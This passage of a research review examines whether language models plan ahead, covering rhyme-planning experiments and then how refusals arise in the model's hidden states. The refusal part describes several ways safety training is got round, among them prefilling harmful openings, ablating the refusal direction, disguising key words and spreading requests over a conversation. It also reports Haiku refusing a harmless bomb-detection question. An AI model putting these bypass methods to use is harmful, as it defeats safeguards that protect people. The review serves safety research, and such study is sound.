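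The researchers also tested the base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been on planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Its cause is less clear, since the planning tasks may just be harder. The tuned model's perfect score isn't evidence against that, because the researchers selected tasks that model could solve.

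Nainani and colleagues often found that the base model had a plan, but a bad one. On the tetrahedral task, it encoded both the "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it produced the right formula when they suppressed the minus sign. On a task that required sorting digits, its plan was "max", while the tuned model's was "sort". Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning improves the choice among plans and does not create the ability to plan. That is plausible, but they describe only these two failures in detail, and they identified the plans with the same loose criteria.

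### One task at a time

The planning horizons in these experiments are short. In the grammar tasks, the model adapts a word to the one immediately after it. In the sorting example, the gap is eight tokens, if the feature represents the digit. Hanna and Ameisen judge that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in Qwen-3 14B. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that the horizon depends on the task and that predictions draw mostly on recent computation.

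Models also don't seem to learn planning as one general skill. Hanna and Ameisen describe it as piecemeal. In the circuits they found, features for a later word activate features for an earlier one, but the model has to learn how to activate the earlier word's features separately for each kind of agreement. Qwen-3 14B plans for "an" and "is" but barely for Spanish gender. The base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the tuned ones at "an" and much worse at "is", although they too could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to what each version was trained on, since articles are very common in ordinary text and arithmetic is a focus of tuning.

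Kim and Lee found a similar gap between two uses of the same knowledge. The direction that switched the article had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the models' answers when they were asked directly whether the made-up word began with a vowel sound.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning is hard to learn, so a model of limited size learns it where it reduces prediction error most. Teacher forcing limits the harm from failing to plan, because a model that misses "an" in training is given the correct article at the next step anyway. On this account, a kind of planning appears early if the situation that calls for it is common and the model has few easier ways to improve.

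## Causal tests on rhyme: planning a line ahead

A model has to look one word ahead to choose between "a" and "an". A rhyming couplet calls for more foresight, because a writer who starts the second line with no ending in mind may find that no last word both rhymes and makes sense. Couplets also suit experiments because researchers know roughly where the planned word will come and can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary.

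### "A starving rabbit"

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it finish the couplet. Under greedy decoding, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" before it began the line. Anthropic had guessed that Claude wrote word by word "without much forethought".

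The feature circuit suggested instead that the model considers rhyming words before it starts the second line. At "grab it", the model activates features for the sound of the rhyme. At the line break, the last token before the second line, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then feed into features that promote "rabbit" seven words later. The candidate features appear to be ordinary word features, like the "accountant" features in Qwen-3. For example, a "green" feature that the researchers found in another poem responds to the word "green" in all kinds of text, even when it is misspelled.

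When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Haiku ended on "habit" much more often and wrote a different line leading up to it, "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also tried suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", at each token in turn. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

The word "like" shows how a planned ending can shape the middle of a line. Its circuit contains the same "rabbit" features, which promote comparisons. Suppose the model gives "rabbit" a 60% chance of ending the line and "habit" 40%. Suppose also that "like" follows "His hunger was" in 90% of the lines that end in "rabbit" and 10% of those that end in "habit". Then

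P(like) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

When "rabbit" is removed at the line break, only the "habit" lines remain, and Haiku's probability of "like" falls to 0.10. Backward planning requires such a change, which would not occur if the model chose its ending only at the last word.

In a wider test, the researchers took 25 random poems and injected "rabbit" or "green". Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other successes were more awkward, such as a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

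The 70% figure measures how well Haiku follows a plan the researchers inserted, not how often it makes its own. They found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have lacked features for the other endings, or Haiku may have chosen those endings without planning ahead.

### The same couplet on a newer model

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state.

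The researchers rewrote the description for the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. In one sample, the next line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked about half the time. A strong enough push eliminated "rabbit", but some of the new lines were incoherent, including one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original finding on Haiku, but the evidence for Opus 4.6 is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that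 their tool may reconstruct it imperfectly.

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 plans its "rabbit" rhyme ahead of time. The steering supports this for the one couplet tested, but Lindsey and colleagues had already published that couplet in March 2025. Opus 4.6 completed it with exactly the same line as Haiku, so the newer model may have recalled a memorized ending instead of working it out. A newly written couplet would have avoided this problem.

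### Changing the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for rhyme planning. They used steering vectors because these don't require a transcoder. They made vectors for 20 pairs of rhyme sounds and added each vector at a single token. For each pair, they sampled 50 completions of 20 first lines, with and without steering.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one, except for the models that rhymed worst. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism", present in models with one billion parameters or more.

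They found something similar when models answered questions. If a question suggested "elephant", for example, they steered the model towards "whale". Steering changed only some answers when the question strongly suggested the original noun, and worked better on neutral questions. The models also switched from "an" to "a", or the reverse, to match the new noun.

In a smaller trial, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B how many of seven keys remained after four were lost. Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the wrong verb alone does not explain the wrong number. This was an unusually good case, though, and on average steering changed the number in no more than 9% of answers.

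### A plan, or a word to look back to?

Steering at the last word of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan ahead. Suppose the line ends in "fright", and the experimenter changes that token's hidden state to resemble the one for "fear". A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line will attend to the altered state and may choose "appear". The experimenter has in effect edited the prompt, as with swapping the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The result shows only that the rhyme depends on the word it has to rhyme with.

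The line break is a better place to intervene because it has no sound of its own. If changing its hidden state redirects the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the rhyme there and used it later. Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from three families. They used five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched hidden states from one version into the other and sampled 20 completions per pair.

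The table shows how often the second line took on the other version's rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which patching the line break changed more than 7% of the rhymes. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the last word influenced the rhyme in the early layers, then lost most of that influence around layer 30, as the line break gained it. The line break's effect peaked at 63%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%. A cross-check with steering vectors, which used far more data, gave the same pattern in the largest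 model of each family, with rates of 85% to 95% at Gemma's line break.

The other large models did contain information about the rhyming word at the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes there predicted that word clearly better than probes one token later. But Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B barely used the information at that position. To produce the rhyme, they apparently relied on the last word before the break.

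In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer of information from the last word to the line break to five attention heads, the separate attention units within a layer. Patching the three that attend most strongly to the last word had almost no effect. Patching all five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions, or 57% in a stricter version that isolated the information the heads took from the last word. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

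This amounts to copying a rhyme from one place to another, and the copy need not be a plan for a particular word. The experiment would give the same result whether the model had stored "must rhyme with fear" or "will end in appear". Maar and colleagues have some evidence on whether models store a sound or a word. They steered at the line break towards either "light" or "night", which share a sound, and this changed the chance of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a sound was more effective, so these models seem to store mainly the sound, though the larger one also seems to have some preference for a word. Haiku differs, since it would end a line on "green" whatever the rhyme was supposed to be.

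Maar and colleagues also found that the line break matters in Gemma 2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui did not test. One of Gemma's features responds to words that rhyme with "night". In 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was regularly active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second line, when there was nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at the line break.

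Even these models can get the rhyme from either the last word of the first line or the line break. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that read both positions accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. Gemma 3 27B rhymed badly when the researchers blocked attention to both positions, but blocking either one alone had little effect on its rhyming. Haiku may also be able to use either position. Lindsey and colleagues injected features for whole words at each position but, as Maar and colleagues point out, did not analyse what the model represents at the last word of the first line.

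### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

A model can rhyme without planning if it looks back at the previous line when choosing its last word, but then the earlier words in its line won't have prepared for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested for this preparation. After a first line that ends in "brick", a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to finish "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to an "-ick" rhyme, it should produce an "-ick" word more often than chance.

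All 23 models did so. Steered lines also leaned towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines leaned towards theirs. This is the best evidence of backward planning across open models, though a simpler process could explain part of it. Rhyming words sometimes belong to the same subject, so a line about the moon makes "light", "night" and "bright" more likely whether or not the model planned for that sound. A steering vector could carry some of this subject matter too, although averaging over 85 lines should remove much of it.

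The test also doesn't show how early in a line the coming rhyme starts to influence the choice of words. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme usually made a significant difference only towards the end of the second line. If a line ends with "in vain", the model could have prepared for the rhyme just one word earlier, which is no further ahead than choosing "an" before "accountant".

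Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 also starts planning late. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model starts its second line with little sign of planning. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which activates features for the "-ayed" sound, and the model completes the line as "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

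Hanna and Ameisen tested these rhyme features by suppressing them at the end of the first line and boosting those of another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is a moderate success, since the 14B model produced an exact rhyme only 60% of the time even without steering. The result doesn't show that the model had chosen an ending, though Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning, because they intervened at the end of the first line, where the model would look back for the rhyme anyway.

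Their test of backward planning was stricter. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then let the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the line written under steering prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original did. When the researchers stopped steering, the model finished the lines written under steering with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

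These results don't necessarily contradict those of Maar and colleagues, who removed the first line, so that even a slight lean towards the rhyme in the second line could show up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering was still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a slight lean. Taken together, the results most likely mean that many models' lines lean a little towards their rhymes without being built around them.

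In a few Qwen-3 couplets, there was something closer to a planned word: a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers steered children's stories with such features, larger models produced a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", in a minority of cases, depending on the strength of the steering. The researchers regard this as a possible beginning of planning over short phrases.

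Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Using the same criteria as for code, they found no sign of a plan in the words leading up to "habit". One group of features tracked the sound of the rhyme and another the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. They call this improvisation and conclude that planning is not universal. The test covered only one couplet and one small model, but the result fits what the other studies found in models of that size.

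### A replication that moved

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported a planning site in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. This appeared to confirm the Haiku result but turned out not to. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about", and Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and injected "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 46% at one position and stayed near one in 20 million at all the others.

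The sharp spike looked like the one in Haiku, but it came at the last token of the prompt, right before the word to be written, not at the line break. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin accepted that this difference mattered, because further experiments had shown that the line break had no causal effect on the rhyme in these models. Jacopin also withdrew an analysis that had used features from the wrong point in the network, and narrowed the claim that only transcoders can reveal planning to a comparison with the six other methods tried.

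In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported further experiments on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the most telling one, the models wrote the whole last line while Jacopin steered them at the line break before it. With steering, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with "around", which it never did without steering. But the rhyme, about six words later, did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". Slightly more lines had the injected rhyme, but this increase disappeared when Jacopin excluded lines that ended on the injected word itself.

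Injecting a word at the line break can therefore make the model write it immediately. This makes Haiku's behaviour more impressive, because Haiku wrote a line that led up to the injected word and ended with it.

Transcoder features might have missed a plan, so Jacopin also patched the line break's entire hidden state at every layer in Gemma 2 2B, the only one of these models that rhymed well enough for the test. The replacement came from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the third line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The hidden states at the two line breaks differed, so they reflected the changed word, but the model did not use that information for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same in the small models they patched.

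Jacopin does not claim that this refutes the Haiku finding. The small models may be too small to plan from the line break.

### From "universal" to "rare"

The studies reach strikingly different verdicts, but they also looked in different places and for different things.

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | What they looked for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break, compared with other tokens | New ending and a line to suit it | Plans, with features found in about half of poems |
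| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Last word or line break | New rhyme and a line that leans towards it | Universal |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | End of first line | New rhyme and a line that makes it easier to reach | Forward planning, little backward |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Last word and line break, compared | New rhyme after patching | Line break used only by Gemma 3 27B |
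| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Every token before the rhyme | Feature for the rhyme word that also changes earlier words | Improvises |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B–2.6B | Line break and other tokens | New rhyme from the line break | Not found |

The two studies' headline claims conflict mostly because they concern different positions, and their measurements conflict much less. Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position had the largest effect, and intervening at the last word worked in every model. Ma and Rui also found that the last word worked in nearly every model, but they reserved their strongest claim for the line break. Gemma 3 27B is the only model that both studies found to use the line break.

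The studies also used different criteria. Hanna and Ameisen count a changed rhyme as enough for forward planning, but the behavior they report as rare is preparing for the ending earlier in the line. Ma and Rui did not test for such preparation, and their prompts included the first three words of the second line, which left little of the line for a plan to shape.

The strength of the intervention is harder to compare across papers. According to Jacopin, Lindsey and colleagues did not publish the strength they used. Jacopin found that the best strength varied 25-fold between combinations of model and transcoder. In one case, injecting one feature raised the word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another raised it nearly 34,000-fold. Jacopin also objects that multiplying every steering vector by 1.5, as Maar and colleagues did, produces interventions of very different sizes in different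 models. Before multiplication, such vectors had a length of about 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Success rates from different models are therefore weak evidence of which one plans more.

Models rely on a representation of the rhyme sound near the end of the first line, and "universal" is a fair description of that finding. The word is too strong for planning in the stricter sense, where the model picks an ending for the next line before starting it and then writes towards that ending. The only convincing evidence for this stricter kind of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with partial support from Opus 4.6. In open models, the wording of a line shifts somewhat towards its rhyme, but nobody has shown that a word chosen in advance causes the shift.

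### About eight tokens

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the carrot couplet, the distance is seven words. These distances are much longer than the one-word gap in "an accountant", and they appear to be about the longest over which anyone has causal evidence that a language model chose earlier words to suit a later one.

Couplets are also a favourable case because, unlike most text, they make it clear when the planned word is due and limit the choice to a short list of rhymes. All of these experiments asked for a rhyme with the line immediately before. A simple way to test whether models can plan further ahead would be to use a scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, which would require the model to carry a rhyme across the line in between.

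Larger models generally do better, but size isn't the only factor. Llama 3.1 70B did not use the line break in Ma and Rui's patching experiments, while Maar and colleagues could steer the smaller Gemma 2 9B from there. Ma and Rui do not know what sets Gemma 3 27B apart from the other models they tested. Training may explain part of the difference, since instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models in most of Maar and colleagues' comparisons. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs puts more pressure on it to plan, but nobody has tested this by comparing couplets before and after such training.

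Opus 4.6 appears to be the newest model with a published causal test of this kind, and that test used a single, already famous couplet. Outside researchers cannot intervene on the hidden states of a closed model, so the strongest systems of late 2026 remain untested unless their developers test them. The clearest evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024. Its successors may plan much further ahead, or may still plan about a line at a time.

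## Refusals: is the decision made before the answer begins?

When someone asks a chat model for help with a crime, it usually replies with something like "I cannot help with that". A model that doesn't write out any reasoning first has to choose between refusing and answering at its first token, so its hidden states at the end of the prompt must already favour one. The model may have foreseen the harmful answer it would otherwise write, or it may only have recognised the type of request, which takes no foresight.

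### From a harmful request to "I cannot"

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the hidden states of chat models on harmful and harmless requests. They averaged each group and subtracted one from the other:

r = mean hidden state on harmful requests − mean hidden state on harmless requests.

Researchers now call r the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from the hidden states at every layer and position, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. The hidden states therefore contain the information, and it affects whether the models refuse.

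But the harmful requests in this comparison are also the ones that models refuse, so r could stand for "this is harmful" as well as for "refuse". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting that closes the user's turn. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

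When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its hidden state at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern, starting out like other harmless requests and ending up like refused harmful ones. Over the few tokens between these two points, the hidden states go from reflecting what the user asked to reflecting how the model will respond. A prompt-only baseline that judged requests by their harmfulness would mispredict the response in all of these cases, so the state at the end of the prompt contains information about this model's own decision.

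The harmfulness and refusal directions have little in common. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They also asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No".

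The refusal direction therefore seems to promote negative-sounding words more than any judgement about the request. A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that saying "No" to a question isn't a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at this shallow level, by eliciting the words that models have learned to use when refusing.

A model's ability to recognize harmful requests is also harder to remove than its tendency to refuse them. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their representation of harmfulness. A detector built on that representation caught 75% of harmful requests to Qwen2 that used persuasive arguments, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests, caught 17.8%.

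Later work suggests that the single-direction account is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were the most alike. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, plus others that shape the style of each kind of refusal.

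### Foresight or a reading of the prompt?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and it declined. The refusal required a small inference, because Haiku will advertise either product alone, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. The researchers traced the circuit behind the refusal back from "I", the word that usually begins Haiku's refusals.

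They then looked at how such features connect across many harmful prompts. Features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which lead to refusal. The features for particular dangers mostly respond to ordinary text, but feature sets learned only from the model's original training text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that safety training then connects them to each other and to refusal.

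No part of this account represents the advertisement that Haiku would have written. Working out that two cleaning products are dangerous together takes more than matching keywords, but it is still a conclusion about the request rather than about the answer. The graphs miss a lot, so Haiku could have represented its answer in advance without them showing it.

A mistake by the same model is better evidence that there was no preview. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Haiku refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, in which the word "bomb" was written oddly, saying that it doesn't give advice about "creating explosives or weapons". When the word is written normally, Haiku recommends leaving the area and calling the police. A preview of that answer would have given it no grounds to refuse.

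The circuit ran from "bomb" to refusal and made little use of the rest of the question. Haiku produced "creating" only mid-sentence, apparently because it had begun a refusal and had to name something bad to refuse. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", the user's actual topic. Anthropic calls this work preliminary and could not establish what triggered the refusal, but Haiku had evidently started to refuse before it settled what it was refusing.

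### Safety that is a few tokens deep

A model that has decided to refuse could still plan the rest of its refusal, but it doesn't need to. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then supplied base models, which had no safety training, with the first words of a refusal. The table shows the percentage of the resulting answers that were harmful.

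| Supplied opening | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Starting a base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" made it about as safe as a model with safety training, even though the base model had none. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who write those words rarely go on to give instructions. The opening is enough to keep the refusal going, so the model's hidden states don't have to contain a plan for the rest of it.

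Safety training seems to take advantage of this. Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to a trained model and its base version, and measured how far apart their predictions were at each token:

D(k) = KL( trained model's prediction for token k ‖ base model's prediction for token k ).

Both models saw the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. D(k) was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

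Shallow training can look very good in tests. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 50% of the time and finishes 90% of the harmful answers it starts. If training lowers the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of a complete harmful answer drops from 45% to 0.09%. But if something gets the model past the opening, it will still finish 90% of the time. The trained Llama 2 produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were.

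Qi and colleagues give two reasons why safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it is rarely trained to recover from a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason why nearly all the learning happens at the start of a refusal, even when the model trains on the full text. Training raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose that after a harmful request, the base model gives "I", the first word of the refusal, a probability of 2%, and gives a word late in the refusal 98%. The increase is then proportional to 0.98 for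 "I" and only 0.02 for the later word.

The proof assumes that late tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama models measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, where the training signal is still half its maximum. The proof therefore explains why the model learns less from later tokens, but not why it would learn almost nothing from them.

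This is nearly the opposite of the path-star graphs, where the first step was the only one models failed to learn, because it required a search. A model that already recognises harmful requests only has to connect that recognition to a few opening words.

Qi and colleagues addressed this by training the model to recover from bad starts. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model practised refusing straight away. The rest of the time, it was given the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to refuse from there. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token bad start, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40 tokens. On ordinary requests, the model's win rate against an older model dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo its safety.

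### How far this holds for newer models

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with much longer harmful beginnings. On one standard set of requests, a 25-token beginning cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Models trained with recovery examples refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens, well beyond the 100 that Qi and colleagues had trained on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training makes models fail later in the answer but doesn't prevent the failure.

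These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. The researchers looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so an answer that turned harmless without one counted as a failure. Some frontier models can also detect when someone else has written part of their answer, and their responses may depend on that as well as on the harm.

Better training can spread the effect over more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages on the same kind of data. The models trained in stages also resisted bad starts better.

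Shallow alignment was still the normal assumption in late 2026. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) build on this assumption by having the model write down a decision before it replies. They note that models now refuse direct harmful requests reliably but do far worse when the same request is spread over a conversation. Averaged over five sets of such conversations, Llama 3.1 8B replied safely 59.9% of the time and Qwen3 8B 46.1%.

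We would expect that gap if the model judges requests, because no single message looks dangerous even though the final answer is as harmful as if the user had asked for it outright. A model that foresaw its own answer would have much less trouble recognizing the harm.

### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so they don't have to decide at the first token whether to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested when these models decide. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers had four open models each write five separate lines of reasoning, then sampled five answers from each line.

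The models' answers varied much less after one particular line of reasoning than they did overall. If the models had decided before they began to reason, the answers would have varied as much in both cases. On some prompts, one line of reasoning always led to a refusal and another always led to a harmful answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete.

The decision can come very early in the reasoning, though. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first sentence seems to steer the text that follows, as the opening words of a refusal do, rather than reflect a judgment about the request or foresight of two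 different answers. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome developed more gradually.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed a refusal direction from these reasoning models. The models then complied more often, but the effect was less reliable than in models that don't reason, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from a model's other abilities when the model reasons.

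A reasoning model can also appear to decide to refuse and then comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed formatting that ends the reasoning and introduces the answer. The models then complied. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

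The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that work against refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Retraining on the examples with the steepest drop, less than 2% of the full set, worked about as well as other ways of choosing safety data. Both results suggest that the models had the information they needed to refuse, but something in the last step kept it from affecting the answer.

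Yin and colleagues describe this as the model losing an intention to refuse, but the early signal may instead reflect recognition of harm. They trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so it could not distinguish "I will refuse" from "this is harmful". Given the work of Zhao and colleagues, it seems at least as likely that the model recognises the harm throughout but never decides to refuse. Either way, a strong signal halfway through the reasoning does not guarantee what the model will do at the end.

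### Recognising the request too late

In another experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues disguised the key word of a request for bomb-making instructions, so the model had to work out the word. Haiku wrote the word, began to explain how to make a bomb, finished its sentence and only then added that it could not give detailed instructions.

The circuit suggests that Haiku didn't represent the word "bomb" until it had written it. Separate parts of the model each promoted a piece of the word, and together they produced the right spelling, but nothing in the hidden states combined the pieces into the idea of a bomb. In the carrot couplet, by contrast, the same model had "rabbit" in its hidden states seven words before writing it. So a model that plans a word in one setting evidently doesn't always do so in another, even when the second word matters far more.

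Haiku also didn't refuse as soon as the word "bomb" appeared, because it represented bombs but had not yet connected them with the user's request to make one. Two features related to harmful requests were only about 30% and 10% as active as they are on a plain request. When the researchers activated a feature for making bombs at that point, Haiku could refuse immediately. Without this intervention, it made the connection only after writing "To make a bomb".

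By then Haiku was in the middle of a sentence. At first, the probability that it would break off to refuse was about 5%. A little later, it avoided complying in about 30% of completions, but after that it nearly always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. Features for the start of a new sentence, together with those for harmful requests, then produced "However". Haiku finished the harmful sentence because of the same tendency to keep its text grammatical that made it finish a mistaken refusal in the bomb-detection case.

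If Haiku had represented the content of even its first sentence before starting it, the features for making bombs would have been active early enough to help trigger a refusal. This evidence comes from a single prompt, and the researchers could not fully explain why the refusal circuit stayed inactive for so long.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with three kinds of disguised request. At the end of the prompt, each kind weakened the model's signal for harmfulness, for refusal or for both. During the answer, both signals returned, strongly for two kinds and more weakly for the third, but the models kept answering. The recovery may look clearer than it is, because the researchers plotted each kind of request at the token where its signals peaked. They conclude that the models detect the harm in what they are writing too late to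 stop.

### Stopping midway

If a model recognizes harm while it is answering, developers can try to act on that recognition then. To find where it is easiest to detect, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from thousands of harmful and harmless answers, every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens in. Just after the prompt, harmful and harmless cases were hard to tell apart. As the answer went on, the hidden state at the last token written became, if anything, less useful for telling them apart.

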